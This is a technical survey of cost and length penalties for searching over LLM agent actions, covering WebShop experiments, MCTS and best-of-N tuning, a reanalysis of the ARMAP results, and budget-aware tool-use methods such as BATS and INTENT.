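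*ML-Tool-Bench* (2025), which tests tool-using agents on machine-learning competitions, found that running attempts to the end was impractical and that even looking three to five steps ahead used too many resources. Its tree searches instead score unfinished states directly and subtract 0.1 for each level of depth, which is a length penalty with λ = 0.1. All of its Monte Carlo searches used this penalty, so comparing them doesn't show the penalty's effect. The penalty also favours shallow states. A state two actions in loses 0.2 and a state six actions in loses 0.6, even if the first needs ten more actions and the second needs one.

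### Rescaling the exploration constant

The exploration bonus has to match the scale of the totals. Multiplying both the totals and c by ten doesn't change which action the search picks, but multiplying only the totals makes the bonus a tenth as important. In *EXACT*, Yu, Peng and colleagues (2025) searched websites with GPT-4o and set c to 1, with values between 0 and 1. Suppose a state has ten visits, and the search has taken one action five times and another once. The formula above gives them bonuses of 0.62 and 1.07, so the search picks the less-tried action unless its value is more than 0.45 lower, which is a sensible balance on a scale from 0 to 1.

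A penalty of one point per dollar can create score gaps that far outweigh the search's exploration bonus. Among the four invented candidates A to D, priced at $55, $48, $30 and $40, the cheapest had a total score 9.5 points above the next best. If each product lay behind a different action and the search had tried each once, it would need roughly 10⁷⁸ visits before the bonus sent it back to the second-best branch. In practice, it would keep returning to the cheapest product found so far.

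The constant c should therefore grow in proportion to the spread of totals. For the four candidates, the gap between the best and worst total is 1.2 at 0.1 points per action but 23.4 at one point per dollar. A saved set of best-of-N attempts gives a rough estimate of this spread before the tree search starts. Alternatively, the search can rescale the totals within each tree to run from 0 to 1 and leave c unchanged. Rescaling the totals keeps the exchange rate the same because it shrinks the score and the penalty together, whereas rescaling only the prices would change how much a dollar is worth.

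The starting value of an untried action also matters. Putta and colleagues start every action at 0, which is harmless when results lie between 0 and 1. But if a penalty makes every total negative, 0 is higher than any value the search has found, so the search will try every new action before returning to a promising one. Starting each action at its parent's value avoids this. The problem is worst when the search can explore only a few trajectories. Chen and colleagues considered up to ten actions per state and explored at most ten trajectories, so a search that tried ten opening actions would have no trajectories left to follow up the best one.

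When the search ends, Yu and colleagues take the most-visited action. With a stored maximum, returning the trajectory with the highest total makes more sense, because a short route found in the last round may have the highest total but only one visit.

### Reflexion and its threshold

Reflexion, which has the agent retry a task with notes on its earlier mistakes, stops when the learned score passes a threshold. Chen and colleagues allow up to ten trials. If none passes, they return the last trial in WebShop and the first in ScienceWorld.

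Subtracting a penalty lowers every total, so a threshold set for the plain score becomes too strict. If the threshold is 1.5 and the penalty is λ = 0.1 per action, a purchase that scores 1.8 in four actions has a total of 1.4, and the agent starts again although the purchase was fine. If no attempt can pass, the agent uses all ten trials and returns the last, which may be worse than an earlier one.

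The remedy is to lower the threshold by λ times an acceptable cost. If four actions are acceptable, the threshold falls from 1.5 to 1.1, so a four-action purchase still needs a score of 1.5, while a seven-action purchase needs 1.8. Returning the trial with the highest total, rather than the last one, fixes the other problem.

The notes must also reflect the new target. An agent that sees only a low total may switch to a different product when it needed a shorter route to the same one. Because the notes become part of the agent's prompt, notes that explain the low total can let Reflexion produce behaviour the agent would otherwise rarely have shown. Chen and colleagues tested penalties only with best-of-N and tree search, so combining them with Reflexion remains untested. Weaker agents may gain little. On ScienceWorld's seen tasks, Reflexion without a penalty raised Phi's score only from 9.5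 to 9.6, and Chen and colleagues suspect that the method needs an agent good at learning from trial and error.

### Predicting the value of a single step

*AgentPRM* (2025) trains a model to judge a language-model agent's actions without playing out the rest of the trajectory, which could save computation during search. It defines an action's value as the expected probability of eventual success after taking it, and uses the predicted values in best-of-N or tree search. The definition has no penalty for extra steps, so an action that leads to success in two clicks has the same value as one that leads there in ten.

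A penalised version needs a second prediction:

value of action a = probability of success after a − λ × expected cost from a onwards

Suppose an agent on a product page can either buy immediately, which takes one action and succeeds 70% of the time, or read the description first, which takes three actions in all and succeeds 80% of the time. With a penalty of λ = 0.02 per action, buying is worth 0.68 and reading first is worth 0.74. At λ = 0.06, buying is worth 0.64 and reading first is worth 0.62. The preference switches at λ = 0.05, where the penalty for two extra actions equals the ten-percentage-point gain in success rate. A penalty only on past actions could not cause this switch, because both choices follow the same past actions. Such a penalty matters only when the search compares states at different depths.

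Predicting success and cost separately lets the user change λ without retraining, whereas a model trained on the combined total is tied to one weight. *Optimizing the Cost-Quality Tradeoff of Agentic Theorem Provers in Lean* (2026) makes separate predictions for agents that write proofs in Lean, a language whose software checks each proof. It estimates the cost of the next attempt as the average number of tokens used by earlier attempts at the same theorem. For the chance of success, it fits a logistic regression to features of the history and the number of attempts so far. Using the average assumes that attempts at the same theorem have similar costs. That assumption wouldn't hold for clicks in an online shop, where the number still needed depends heavily on the current page.

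Another option is to ask a language model to estimate the budget. Lin and colleagues had models give a range or answer "impossible". They measured how often a model would have wrongly stopped a run and how many tokens it would have saved on runs that failed. The same measures would suit a search that abandons branches when their predicted budget is too high.

The predicted cost of continuing from a page depends on which agent's behaviour the cost model was trained on. If it was trained on the base agent's usual behaviour, its predictions will be too high for a steered agent, which will take a shorter route from the same page. These overestimates penalise promising early pages too much. Refitting the cost model on new trajectories from the steered agent would reduce this error.

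*Spend Less, Reason Better*, which runs a tree search within a fixed budget, predicts the change in value instead, because language models tend to give mediocre steps high absolute scores. Its critic, the model that judges each step, estimates how much the latest action added. The search adds this estimate to the parent's value and limits the result to a fixed range. A redundant tool call therefore gains nothing, even without an explicit penalty on calls. If a penalty is used, it is safer to subtract it after limiting the value. Otherwise, if values can't fall below 0, routes with totals of −0.2 and −3 both score 0.

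### The ideal reweighting

Best-of-N and tree search look for the single best trajectory. A different aim is to shift the agent's whole range of behaviour towards higher totals while keeping it close to what the base agent would do. Write π₀(h) for the probability that the base agent produces trajectory h, and T(h) for the penalised total R(x,h) − λC(h). The task is to choose new probabilities π that maximise

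(average of T under π) − β KL(π‖π₀)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far π departs from π₀, which is zero only when the two are identical. The number β sets how much a departure costs. The solution is

π*(h) = π₀(h) exp((R(x,h) − λC(h))/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting this π* into the definition of KL(π‖π*) and rearranging gives

(average of T under π) − β KL(π‖π₀) = β log Z − β KL(π‖π*)

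The first term on the right doesn't depend on π. The second is never positive and equals zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the unique maximizer.

With a length penalty, every extra action multiplies a trajectory's weight by e^(−λ/β). At λ = 0.3 and β = 0.5, that factor is 0.55, so three extra actions reduce the weight to about a sixth. The table applies the formula to candidates A to D, with invented probabilities for the base agent.

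| Candidate | Score | Actions | Total at λ = 0.3 | Base agent | Steered, β = 0.5 | Steered, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 7 | −0.1 | 60% | 56.5% | 24.4% |
| B | 1.6 | 5 | 0.1 | 25% | 35.1% | 75.0% |
| C | 0.4 | 3 | −0.5 | 5% | 2.1% | under 0.1% |
| D | 0.9 | 4 | −0.3 | 10% | 6.3% | 0.5% |

With a large β the agent behaves much as before, so even a correct penalty can have little visible effect. As β approaches 0, the agent always chooses B, as it would if it simply maximized T. A simple approximation is to generate N attempts with the base agent and pick one with probability proportional to exp(T/β). The attempts already reflect π₀, so the selection weights shouldn't include it again.

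### Why a random environment breaks the formula

A trajectory's probability depends on both the agent's choices and the environment's responses, but steering can change only the agent's choices. The formula does not separate the two, so it also raises the probability of favorable responses from the environment.

Suppose two search queries lead to equally good products and the base agent uses them equally often. The first always leads to a purchase in five actions. The second takes three actions half the time and nine the other half, an average of six. At λ/β = 1, the formula gives the second query 3.7 times the weight of the first, because it treats the lucky three-action outcome as something the agent can choose. An agent that controls only the query should instead give the first query e times the weight of the second, or about 2.7 times.

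The correction applies the exponential to each action separately. Putta and colleagues show that, under certain conditions, the best policy multiplies the base agent's probability of an action by exp(Q/β), where Q is the value of taking that action. Q must average over the environment's possible responses. If the environment always responds to an action in the same way, no averaging is needed and the trajectory formula is exact.

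Best-of-N has the same problem when it searches in one environment and acts in another. A route may be short in a simulator because the right product happened to appear first, and repeating the same clicks on the real site may not find it. Storing the maximum value in a search tree has this weakness too. When responses vary, it is safer to store an average or to repeat the winning route several times.

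### Guiding each token

Decoding methods apply the exponential formula to individual tokens. *Common-agency Games for Multi-Objective Test-Time Alignment* presents CAGE, which multiplies the probability of each of the model's 50 most likely next tokens by exp(Y/τ), where τ plays the role of β and Y is the combined adjustment from all the objectives. CAGE treats each objective as a player in a game. Each player chooses an adjustment between zero and its weighted score, and is penalized for the adjustment it applies. Solving the game for every token keeps the result closer to the base model than the simplest choice, which is to set Y to a weighted sum of the reward models' scores. It also discourages making any of the 50 tokens almost impossible.

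The main test used Alpaca-7B, a small open model, on 1,000 prompts designed to draw out harmful replies. It scored each method by hypervolume, the area its trade-offs cover on a graph of helpfulness against harmlessness. CAGE scored 261, compared with 114, 111 and 103 for three earlier methods. That is 129% higher than the best earlier result, although the paper describes it as an improvement of more than 200%. CAGE also used the same small reward models to steer the much larger Alpaca-65B. It scored 356 there, compared with 262 for GenARM, an earlier method that adds the reward models' outputs directly.

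With three objectives (helpfulness, harmlessness and humour), CAGE's gain over GenARM nearly disappeared (7.26 compared with 7.17). CAGE did worse than GenARM when the user gave helpfulness no weight. It also took 67.0 seconds per prompt, compared with 22.3, because it solves a small optimisation problem at each token. The safety test used the same two reward models to assign initial rewards and to judge the final replies, so it offers no independent check on quality.

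All of these results concern written replies. For an agent that clicks, scoring whole actions is more natural than scoring tokens. To penalise clicks token by token, a reward model would have to predict, from a half-written action, how many more actions the task will need. A plain penalty on tokens shortens the agent's writing but does not necessarily reduce its clicks, and could even increase them if the agent skips the reasoning it needs to choose which product to open. Token-level guidance also needs the model's probabilities for many possible next tokens, which providers of closed models may not supply.

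### The limit set by the base agent

If 5% of the base agent's attempts are short enough, the chance that ten attempts include at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Raising that chance to 95% takes 59 attempts. A short attempt also has to buy the right product. If only a fifth of the short ones do, 1% of all attempts are useful, and the chance that ten attempts include at least one useful one is less than 10%.

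Best-of-N can make a trajectory at most N times as likely as it was under the original policy, because it can only select a trajectory that appears among the N attempts. With ten attempts, a behaviour that originally occurs 1% of the time can occur at most 10% of the time, whatever the value of λ. The ideal reweighting doesn't have this limit, so ten attempts approximate it poorly when β is small.

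Tree search can find routes that independent attempts rarely produce. Suppose a short route needs three unusual choices, each with a probability of 20%. A single attempt makes all three 0.8% of the time, and ten independent attempts include such a route 7.7% of the time. A tree search can keep the first unusual choice and try the second from there, provided the agent proposes both and partial progress raises the score.

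Changing the target can't make the agent take actions it never proposes. Putta and colleagues found that one of their trained agents almost always chose from the first page of WebShop results and rarely clicked through to the next. With a price penalty, that agent still won't find a cheaper product on the second page.

Chen and colleagues found a similar limit when they used a larger reward model. It improved Llama 70B's results on ScienceWorld but slightly lowered those of two weaker agents, from 35.7 to 34.3 for Llama 8B and from 20.0 to 19.5 for Phi. They conclude that the agent's own ability "plays a dominant role".

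Before tuning λ, it is worth running the base agent many times on a few tasks and counting the attempts that are both correct and short. If there are almost none, increasing λ will only select short failures. Prompting for short routes on some attempts may add better candidates, even if the agent follows the request unreliably, because the search can discard the attempts where it doesn't.

### The cost of searching

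Chen and colleagues allow up to 100 actions of exploration per purchase, but most attempts in the shop end early. If attempts average five actions, ten attempts take about 50 actions. For a purchase that takes four actions, that is more than twelve exploratory actions for each action in the purchase.

Yu and colleagues compared how many tokens a GPT-4o agent used on four groups of web tasks with ordinary Monte Carlo tree search and without search.

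| Tasks | Tokens, relative to no search | Success without search | Success with tree search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classified advertisements | 7.2 times | 28.6% | 37.6% |
| Reddit | 9.5 times | 13.8% | 23.8% |
| Shopping | 8.9 times | 23.2% | 29.4% |
| GitLab | 5.7 times | 11.3% | 19.9% |

On the shopping tasks, the agent used almost nine times as many tokens when it searched, and its success rate rose by about six percentage points. Searching for shorter routes will therefore usually use more computation than it saves. The search makes sense when the final actions take far more time or effort than the exploration, as when a robot moves slowly or a person has to approve each step.

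On the classified advertisements, Yu and colleagues found that more exploration helped their improved tree search more than best-of-N. Across four budgets, best-of-N rose from 32.5% to 38.9%, and the tree search from 35.0% to 47.5%. Their version also learns from notes on past mistakes and has models debate the value of each state, so the tree is only part of the reason for the difference. Best-of-N involves less waiting, because its attempts can run in parallel, while each round of a tree search depends on the previous ones.

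### Actions that the agent can't undo

*V-VLAPS* (2026), a planning method for robots, describes the standard approach when a good simulator exists, which is to run the whole search in simulation and make only the chosen move in the real world. Reversible web pages come close to this, because an agent can open a product page, read it and go back.

*Task-Aware LLM Council with Adaptive Decision Pathways for Decision Support* (2026) notes that conventional tree search needs a model of the environment that can simulate and reset states. It argues that a language model can plan without one in language-based environments, because the interaction history represents the state. This is true of a text puzzle, where restoring the history restores everything, but not of a live shop, where an order stays in place even if "clicked buy" is deleted from the agent's history.

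Putta and colleagues' experiments show both the benefits and the risks of live search. Tree search raised their untrained agent's success rate in WebShop from 28.6% to 48.4%. In the search they describe, the environment reports whether each attempt succeeded. A real shop wouldn't provide that information, so a search that relies on a learned score instead may not improve results as much. On OpenTable, a live restaurant-booking site, search raised their trained agent's success rate from 81.7% to 95.4%. An attempt succeeded only if the agent clicked to complete the reservation, so a search that runs every attempt to the end could make several bookings for one request. Putta and colleagues warn that mistakes during search may be hard to reverse when they involve emails, payments or official filings.

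When a task ends with a single irreversible step, such as a purchase, the agent can stop each attempt just before that step. The search then compares the attempts, and the agent clicks "buy" only for the best one. Every attempt is one action shorter, so a length penalty still ranks them in the same order. But the reward model was trained on trajectories that end with a purchase, and it may score unfinished ones differently. Adding the planned click to the text before scoring should help, though this needs testing on held-out tasks.

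This doesn't work if an irreversible step comes early. An agent that must email a seller to learn the price has to send ten emails to compare ten sellers. Chen and colleagues point to an alternative by Gu and colleagues (2024), in which a language model predicts the likely results of actions so that the search can avoid carrying out irreversible ones. The search then depends on the accuracy of those predictions. If the model predicts a price wrongly, a price penalty can lead the agent to choose the wrong seller.

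Paid calls are also irreversible, because the money is spent whichever trajectory the search keeps. A search that makes 50 calls at 20 cents each spends $10. If the price penalty saves the user $5 on the product, the user is still $5 worse off overall, even though the chosen trajectory looks cheaper.

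## What the penalties changed in the online-shopping experiment

Chen and colleagues tested the two penalties on Llama 70B in WebShop, using best-of-N and tree search. The averages below come from *Scaling Autonomous Agents via Automatic Reward Modeling And Planning*, the paper that introduced ARMAP. The first row is for greedy decoding, where the agent takes its most likely action at every step without searching.

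| Method | Penalty | Actions | Price | Task reward (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | none | 4.6 | $102.4 | 50.4 |
| Best-of-N | none | 4.7 | $102.2 | 62.0 |
| Best-of-N | length | 3.9 | $98.8 | 60.3 |
| Best-of-N | price | 5.0 | $65.5 | 57.5 |
| Tree search | none | 4.5 | $97.9 | 66.8 |
| Tree search | length | 4.0 | $102.1 | 65.5 |
| Tree search | price | 4.3 | $69.0 | 62.4 |

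Each penalty reduced the quantity it was meant to reduce, whichever search applied it. The differences from the same search without a penalty are:

| Search and penalty | Actions | Price | Task reward | Reward lost per unit saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N, length | −0.8 | −$3.4 | −1.7 | 2.1 points per action |
| Tree search, length | −0.5 | +$4.2 | −1.3 | 2.6 points per action |
| Best-of-N, price | +0.3 | −$36.7 | −4.5 | 0.12 points per dollar |
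| Tree search, price | −0.2 | −$28.9 | −4.4 | 0.15 points per dollar |

The rates in the last column are rough because the published averages are given to only one decimal place. The true rate for tree search with the length penalty could be from 2.0 to 3.5 points per action, so the two searches may have had the same rate.

Search raised task reward above greedy decoding, and the penalties reduced that gain. Best-of-N without a penalty scored 11.6 points higher than greedy decoding. The price penalty reduced this gain by 39% and the gain from tree search by 27%. The length penalties reduced the two gains by 15% and 8%. All the penalised runs still beat greedy decoding, the lowest by 7.1 points.

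Tree search with the price penalty also did slightly better than plain best-of-N on all three measures. On these averages, someone already using best-of-N could switch to it and cut prices by a third without losing task reward.

### How many actions there were to save

A purchase in WebShop takes at least three actions: searching, opening a product and buying it. Plain best-of-N averaged 4.7 actions, only 1.7 above that minimum, and the length penalty removed nearly half of the excess. The same penalty could save far more actions in a setting where agents take thirty steps, many of them unnecessary.

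The penalty probably removed some useful actions. Yao and colleagues told the crowd workers who wrote the instructions to include at least one option, such as a colour. A purchase takes at least three actions, and selecting an option adds a fourth. With the penalty, the average was 3.9 actions. If every trajectory ended in a purchase, at least about a tenth of them must have taken only three actions, too few to include selecting an option.

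Skipped options could explain the whole loss of 1.7 points. If missing an option lowers a purchase's score by 25 points out of 100, as it did with the black-and-blue sneakers, one such mistake in every fifteen purchases would be enough. Yao and colleagues saw something similar when reinforcement learning shortened their agent's trajectories from 9.4 steps to fewer than five. The agent's scores for attributes, product type and price all rose, but the share of requested options it selected fell from 45.2% to 38.9%.

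Chen and colleagues don't break down the task reward in this way. *Evaluating Open-Weight E-Commerce Agents with Environment-Grounded Verification* (2026) points out that WebShop also has no standard labels for whether each action was correct. Scoring options separately would be the easiest way to tell whether the penalty removed wandering or necessary clicks.

### Side effects and an error in the paper's text

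With best-of-N, the price penalty lengthened trajectories from 4.7 to 5.0 actions, possibly because cheaper products appear further down the results or take a second search to find. With tree search, the same penalty shortened trajectories slightly. The length penalty also affected price inconsistently, raising the average by $4.2 with tree search and lowering it by $3.4 with best-of-N.

These side effects may be noise, because a few expensive products can change the average price a lot. Over 80 tasks, buying a $300 sofa instead of a $1,000 one on a single task lowers the average by $8.75, more than either side effect. The savings of $28.9 and $36.7 under the price penalty are more credible because they are much larger and go in the same direction.

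The results in the paper's text don't match its table. According to the text, the length penalty with tree search reduced the average number of actions from 4.5 to 4 and the average price from $97.9 to $69.0. In the table, the average price was $69.0 with the price penalty and $102.1 with the length penalty. The text seems to combine the two runs. The table is more likely to be right, because best-of-N also shows a large fall in price only under the price penalty. A reader who relied on the text would wrongly conclude that shorter trajectories also make purchases 30% cheaper.

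### Why the price penalty cost so little reward

If the search really subtracted one point of learned score per dollar, a loss of four or five points of task reward is surprisingly small. Chen and colleagues don't test why the loss is so small, so the explanations here are inferences.

The agent may have found several products that matched the instruction about equally well at different prices, which is plausible in a shop with more than a million products. In some of the ten attempts, it may also have bought the same product with different options. If those purchases had the same price, the penalty doesn't affect the choice between them, and the learned score can still be used to pick the one with the right colour or size.

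The task reward may have hidden part of the loss, because it includes points for staying within the price limit, which cheaper purchases do more often. Yao and colleagues' imitation-trained agent met the limit in 84% of purchases. If Llama 70B did the same and the penalty brought the other 16% within the limit, the average would rise by as much as 4 points, at 25 points per requirement. A loss of 8.5 points from worse attributes and options would then look like a loss of 4.5.

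Another possibility is that the code applied an unreported scaling to prices. If it divided them by 100 before subtracting them, a $37 saving would be worth only 0.37 points of learned score.

If the search counted abandoned purchases as costing $0, they could explain only a small part of the saving. To produce the whole 36% reduction this way, the agent would have to abandon about 36% of typical tasks, which would lower the reward by about 22 points. The reward actually fell by 4.5 points, so the agent could have abandoned only about 7% of tasks, which would lower the average price by only about $7.

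### What the experiment leaves open

Chen and colleagues report one weight for each penalty, and results from a single weight can make a useful penalty look ineffective. *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (2026) gives an example from training, where agents lost reward for unproductive steps, such as actions that left the page unchanged. A penalty of a tenth of the success reward made training unstable, a hundredth made no difference, and a fortieth gave a clear improvement.

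Another training method, in *From History to State* (2026), subtracts 0.01 per step in WebShop and awards 3.0 for an exactly correct purchase. An agent would have to take 300 extra steps to cancel that award. Learned scores have a different scale, so these numbers don't carry over directly, but they are a reason to try weights well below one point per action.

The results also have no error bars, and the paper doesn't give the number of WebShop tasks. Chen and colleagues say they followed the setup of *AgentBench* (2023), a collection of agent tests, and used the validation split. *AgentBench* has 80 development tasks and 200 test tasks for WebShop, so the validation split may be the 80 development tasks.

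As a rough calculation, if a penalty changes the purchase on 40% of tasks and the resulting changes in reward have a standard deviation of 30 points, the standard error of the average change is about 2.1 points with 80 tasks and 1.3 with 200. The 1.7-point loss under the length penalty could easily be chance in either case. The 4.5-point loss under the price penalty is about two standard errors from zero with 80 tasks and more than three with 200.

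Chen and colleagues didn't compare the penalties with a prompt telling the agent to use few clicks or buy the cheapest suitable product. They also didn't compare them with fine-tuning the agent for either preference, so the experiment can't show that penalties work better than training. They tested the penalties only in WebShop and only on Llama 70B, a model from 2024.

A stronger agent could change the results. Chen and colleagues tested their reward model without penalties on GPT-4o in ALFWorld, a simulated household. Compared with greedy decoding, best-of-N raised the success rate from 82% to 84% on one set of tasks and from 90% to 95% on another. The learned score has less room to improve an agent that already succeeds this often, but a price penalty could still help the agent choose a cheaper product when it finds several suitable ones.

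As of October 2026, no one appears to have published a replication or extension of the penalty experiment. Researchers still use WebShop. For example, *Beyond Corrected Actions* (2026) tests newer Gemma and Nemotron models on 100 fixed tasks in a version with 1,000 products. That version would be a poor test of a price penalty because it has fewer cheap substitutes.

### How to run a fuller test

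The code and the reward model that Heaplax uploaded are public, so much of the work for a rerun is already done. An experimenter can choose weights on WebShop's 1,000 development instructions and report results on its 500 test instructions.

Prices need to stay the same from run to run. Otherwise, the same product could cost $22 in one run and $38 in the next, and the difference would look like an effect of the penalty. The original WebShop draws item prices and price limits at random from a range, according to *ExpeL* (2023), a paper on agents that learn from experience. The *ExpeL* experiments used the average of each range instead.

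For best-of-N, the experimenter can generate ten attempts per task, save each one's learned score, task reward, number of actions and price, and reuse them for every weight. With 500 tasks and about five actions per attempt, this takes roughly 25,000 actions. N has to stay fixed, because twenty attempts will usually include cheaper and shorter ones than ten, whatever the weight.

A reasonable series of weights for length is 0, 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1 and 2 points per action, and one for price could be 0, 0.001, 0.003, 0.01, 0.03, 0.1, 0.3 and 1 point per dollar. Including 1 in both series would also help show whether there was hidden scaling. If a weight of one point per dollar gives a much lower price and reward than Chen and colleagues reported, but a smaller weight matches both of their figures, their code probably scaled the price.

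The experimenter should judge the results by task reward. The search picks candidates with high learned scores, so it tends to pick those that the reward model has overrated. The average learned score of the chosen trajectories will therefore overstate their quality.

Several baselines are available at little extra cost:

| Baseline | What to compare it with |
|---|---|
| A random candidate | Any search, to measure the benefit of choosing at all |
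| The shortest or cheapest completed purchase | A strong penalty, to check whether the learned score still matters |
| The candidate with the best task reward within each cost limit | The penalised search, to measure what errors in the learned score cost |
| A prompt asking for few clicks or a low price, without search | The penalised search, to check whether a prompt is enough |
| The same prompt, with search on the plain score | The same search with a penalty, to measure what the penalty adds |

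The cheapest-purchase baseline matters most for interpreting the existing results. If choosing the cheapest purchase also gives a task reward of about 57.5, the learned score contributed almost nothing to best-of-N under the price penalty, and a user could get the same result without a reward model.

Averages can hide whether the agent bought efficiently or carelessly under the length penalty. The *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that when a model's reasoning is short, the task may have been easy or the model may have guessed. The experimenter should therefore record whether the task reward rose, fell or stayed the same on each task where the penalty shortened the trajectory.

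The experimenter also needs to repeat each run with new attempts. *Learning from Environmental Feedback* (2026) evaluates agents in WebShop with three random seeds and reports the mean and standard deviation. Repeating runs on the same tasks shows how much the results vary between attempts, but not how much they depend on which tasks are in the test. To estimate that, the experimenter can draw 500 tasks at random from the test set, allowing duplicates, and recompute the results for every weight. Doing this a thousand times gives a range for each result.

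Repeating the experiment in a second shop would show whether the results depend on WebShop's products or its scoring. *ShoppingBench* (2025) is a good candidate, with 3,310 instructions and more than 2.5 million products. A length penalty also needs testing on longer tasks, because a WebShop purchase has few actions to remove.

### Drawing and summarising the trade-off curve

The curve for price starts with a graph that has one point for each weight, with average price on the horizontal axis and average task reward on the vertical axis. A point is removed if another point is at least as good on both measures and better on at least one. The remaining points estimate the trade-off curve for that search. The curve for length needs its own graph.

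For each search method, the published results cover only two cases, with and without the price penalty, but these provide a baseline for any weight in between. If a user applied the penalty to a random half of tasks, best-of-N would give an average price of about $83.9 and a task reward of about 59.8. An intermediate weight is worth using only if it does better than this random mix. With a fixed set of candidates, an intermediate weight can't have a lower average learned score than a random mix with the same average price, but it can have a lower task reward if the learned score is inaccurate.

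Hypervolume summarises a whole curve in one number. With two measures, it is the area between the curve and a reference point, which represents the worst result worth counting. Greedy decoding, at $102.4 and 50.4 points, is a natural reference here. For each price up to $102.4, take the best task reward achieved at that price or less, subtract 50.4, and add up the resulting rectangles:

best-of-N: (102.2 − 65.5) × (57.5 − 50.4) + (102.4 − 102.2) × (62.0 − 50.4) ≈ 263

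tree search: (97.9 − 69.0) × (62.4 − 50.4) + (102.4 − 97.9) × (66.8 − 50.4) ≈ 421

These totals use only the runs with no penalty and with the price penalty. Tree search covers 1.6 times the area of best-of-N.

The ratio depends a lot on the reference point. If a user considers any task reward below 57 unacceptable, replacing 50.4 with 57 reduces the areas to about 19 for best-of-N and 200 for tree search, a roughly tenfold difference. Anyone reporting a hypervolume should choose the reference point before seeing the results, state it, and also show the curve. The area also doesn't show that best-of-N reached the lowest average price, $65.5, which matters to a user who can't spend $69.

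## Enforcing a hard budget instead of a penalty

With a hard budget, the search discards every candidate over the limit and keeps the highest-scoring one that remains. If none remains, it must report failure or request a larger budget, whereas a search with a penalty always returns a candidate.

The case for a hard limit is strongest when the agent can't spend more than a fixed amount, such as the balance of a prepaid account. A penalty discourages overspending but allows it whenever the gain in score is large enough. An agent can also exceed a limit of $10 per task while keeping its average spending low. For example, if it spends $2 on each of nine tasks and $32 on the tenth, it averages $5 per task.

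A limit also works better than a penalty when prices change from task to task. Suppose a user has tuned λ so that an agent spends about $5 per task on paid tools. If the tools double in price, the same λ will lead to a different total and the user will have to tune it again, but a $5 limit still caps spending at $5. This matters only to users who want to control the total. Someone who knows what a better answer is worth in dollars should keep λ as it is and accept the new spending.

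Most people can set a budget more easily than an exchange rate between dollars and a learned score. Choosing the best rate requires knowing how much a slightly larger budget would improve accuracy, as *CLAUSE* (2025) shows for average budgets under standard conditions.

A limit alone doesn't reward spending less. With a limit of $50, the search picks a product that scores 1.60 and costs $48 over one that scores 1.59 and costs $20. Adding a small penalty for spending below the limit fixes this. With a penalty of 0.001 per dollar, the scores become 1.552 and 1.570, so the search picks the cheaper product.

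When an agent uses up its budget as it works, discarding finished candidates is too late to prevent overspending, so the methods below act during the run. They limit the agent's spending on tool calls and tokens, not the price of anything it buys for the user.

### Telling the agent how much is left

*Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adds a short notice after every tool response, showing how many calls the agent has used and how many remain. The prompt also gives instructions for each budget level. With at least 70% of its searches left, the agent should send three to five varied queries at once. Between 30% and 70%, it should send two or three more precise ones, and between 10% and 30% only one. Below 10%, it should avoid the tool unless a call is essential. The notice is meant to help the agent plan, while the program enforces the limit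 by stopping the run when the calls run out.

The table shows the share of tasks that agents completed correctly with and without the notice.

| Task | Model | Limit on calls | Without notice | With notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web research (BrowseComp) | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 per tool | 10.3% | 12.8% |
| Web research (BrowseComp) | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100 per tool | 12.6% | 14.6% |
| Customer service (τ²-bench) | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 | 47.8% | 55.5% |
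| Customer service (τ²-bench) | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50 | 59.0% | 63.2% |
| Coding (SWE-bench Verified) | Gemini 3 Flash | 50 | 36.8% | 55.4% |
| Coding (SWE-bench Verified) | Gemini 3 Flash | 70 | 63.0% | 70.0% |

The largest gain was in coding with a limit of 50 calls. Without the notice, the agent used 46 calls on average, so many runs probably hit the limit before the agent submitted a fix. Giving the agent ten extra calls instead of the notice raised the result to 53.2%, slightly below the result with the notice alone.

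With a limit of ten calls per tool on BrowseComp, the notice raised the cost per question from 5.2 to 6.8 cents, because the agent used more of its allowance. The notice saved money only in comparison with a higher limit. With the notice and ten calls, the agent was about as accurate as it was with 100 calls and no notice, which cost 9.9 cents. The program has to track usage, since Liu and colleagues found that models often underestimate how much they have used.

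The fuller method, BATS, adds a plan and checks each proposed answer. The plan is a checklist that records how many calls each step used. When the agent proposes an answer, the model marks each condition in the question as satisfied, contradicted or impossible to verify. It then accepts the answer, continues along the same line or starts a different one, depending partly on the remaining budget. When the budget runs out, a language model picks the best of the accepted answers.

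With the same limit of 100 calls per tool, BATS answered 24.6% of BrowseComp questions using Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared with 12.6% for the plain agent. BATS averaged 87 searches and 14 page visits per question, at about $1.10, while the plain agent stopped after about 14 searches and one page visit, at about $0.10. When BATS stopped at its first accepted answer, its accuracy was 18.7%.

Comparing costs at equal accuracy is more informative. On BrowseComp-ZH, a similar set of questions in Chinese, the version of BATS that stops early answered more than 37% correctly for about $0.23 per question. Majority voting over independent attempts cost more than $0.50 per question to reach a similar level. BATS therefore seems to use money about twice as efficiently, a smaller advantage than the results at a shared limit suggest.

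### Checking the whole plan before each call

Counting calls works when they all cost about the same. When prices differ, one early purchase can leave too little for the rest of the plan. *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models* describes an agent with 50 credits that had to fetch Google's quarterly cash flow, balance sheet, income statement and financial ratios. The agent knew the price of every tool and saw its balance after each call. It spent 38 credits on the cash flow, noted that it had 12 left, and then bought the balance sheet for 23, which put it 11 credits over budget.

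Blocking the second purchase would have kept the agent within budget, but it would have had only 12 credits for everything else. INTENT, the method that the paper proposes, therefore estimates the cost of the whole remaining plan before it allows a call:

1. The agent proposes a call, which INTENT holds back.
2. A small language model, trained on past tool responses, writes a plausible successful response to the call. The agent continues from there, and the small model supplies a successful response to every further call until the agent is ready to answer. This reveals which calls the agent plans to make without paying for any of them.
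3. A classifier estimates each planned call's chance of giving the agent what it wants.
4. INTENT divides the price of each call by its chance of success and adds up the results.
5. INTENT multiplies the total by a risk factor γ, which was 0.5 in the main experiments. It allows the call if the result is within the remaining budget and the agent can afford the call itself. Otherwise, it shows the agent the planned calls with their prices and chances of success, and the agent revises its plan.

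The division in Step 4 assumes that the agent repeats a call until it works. If each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the expected number of tries n satisfies

n = 1 + (1 − p)n

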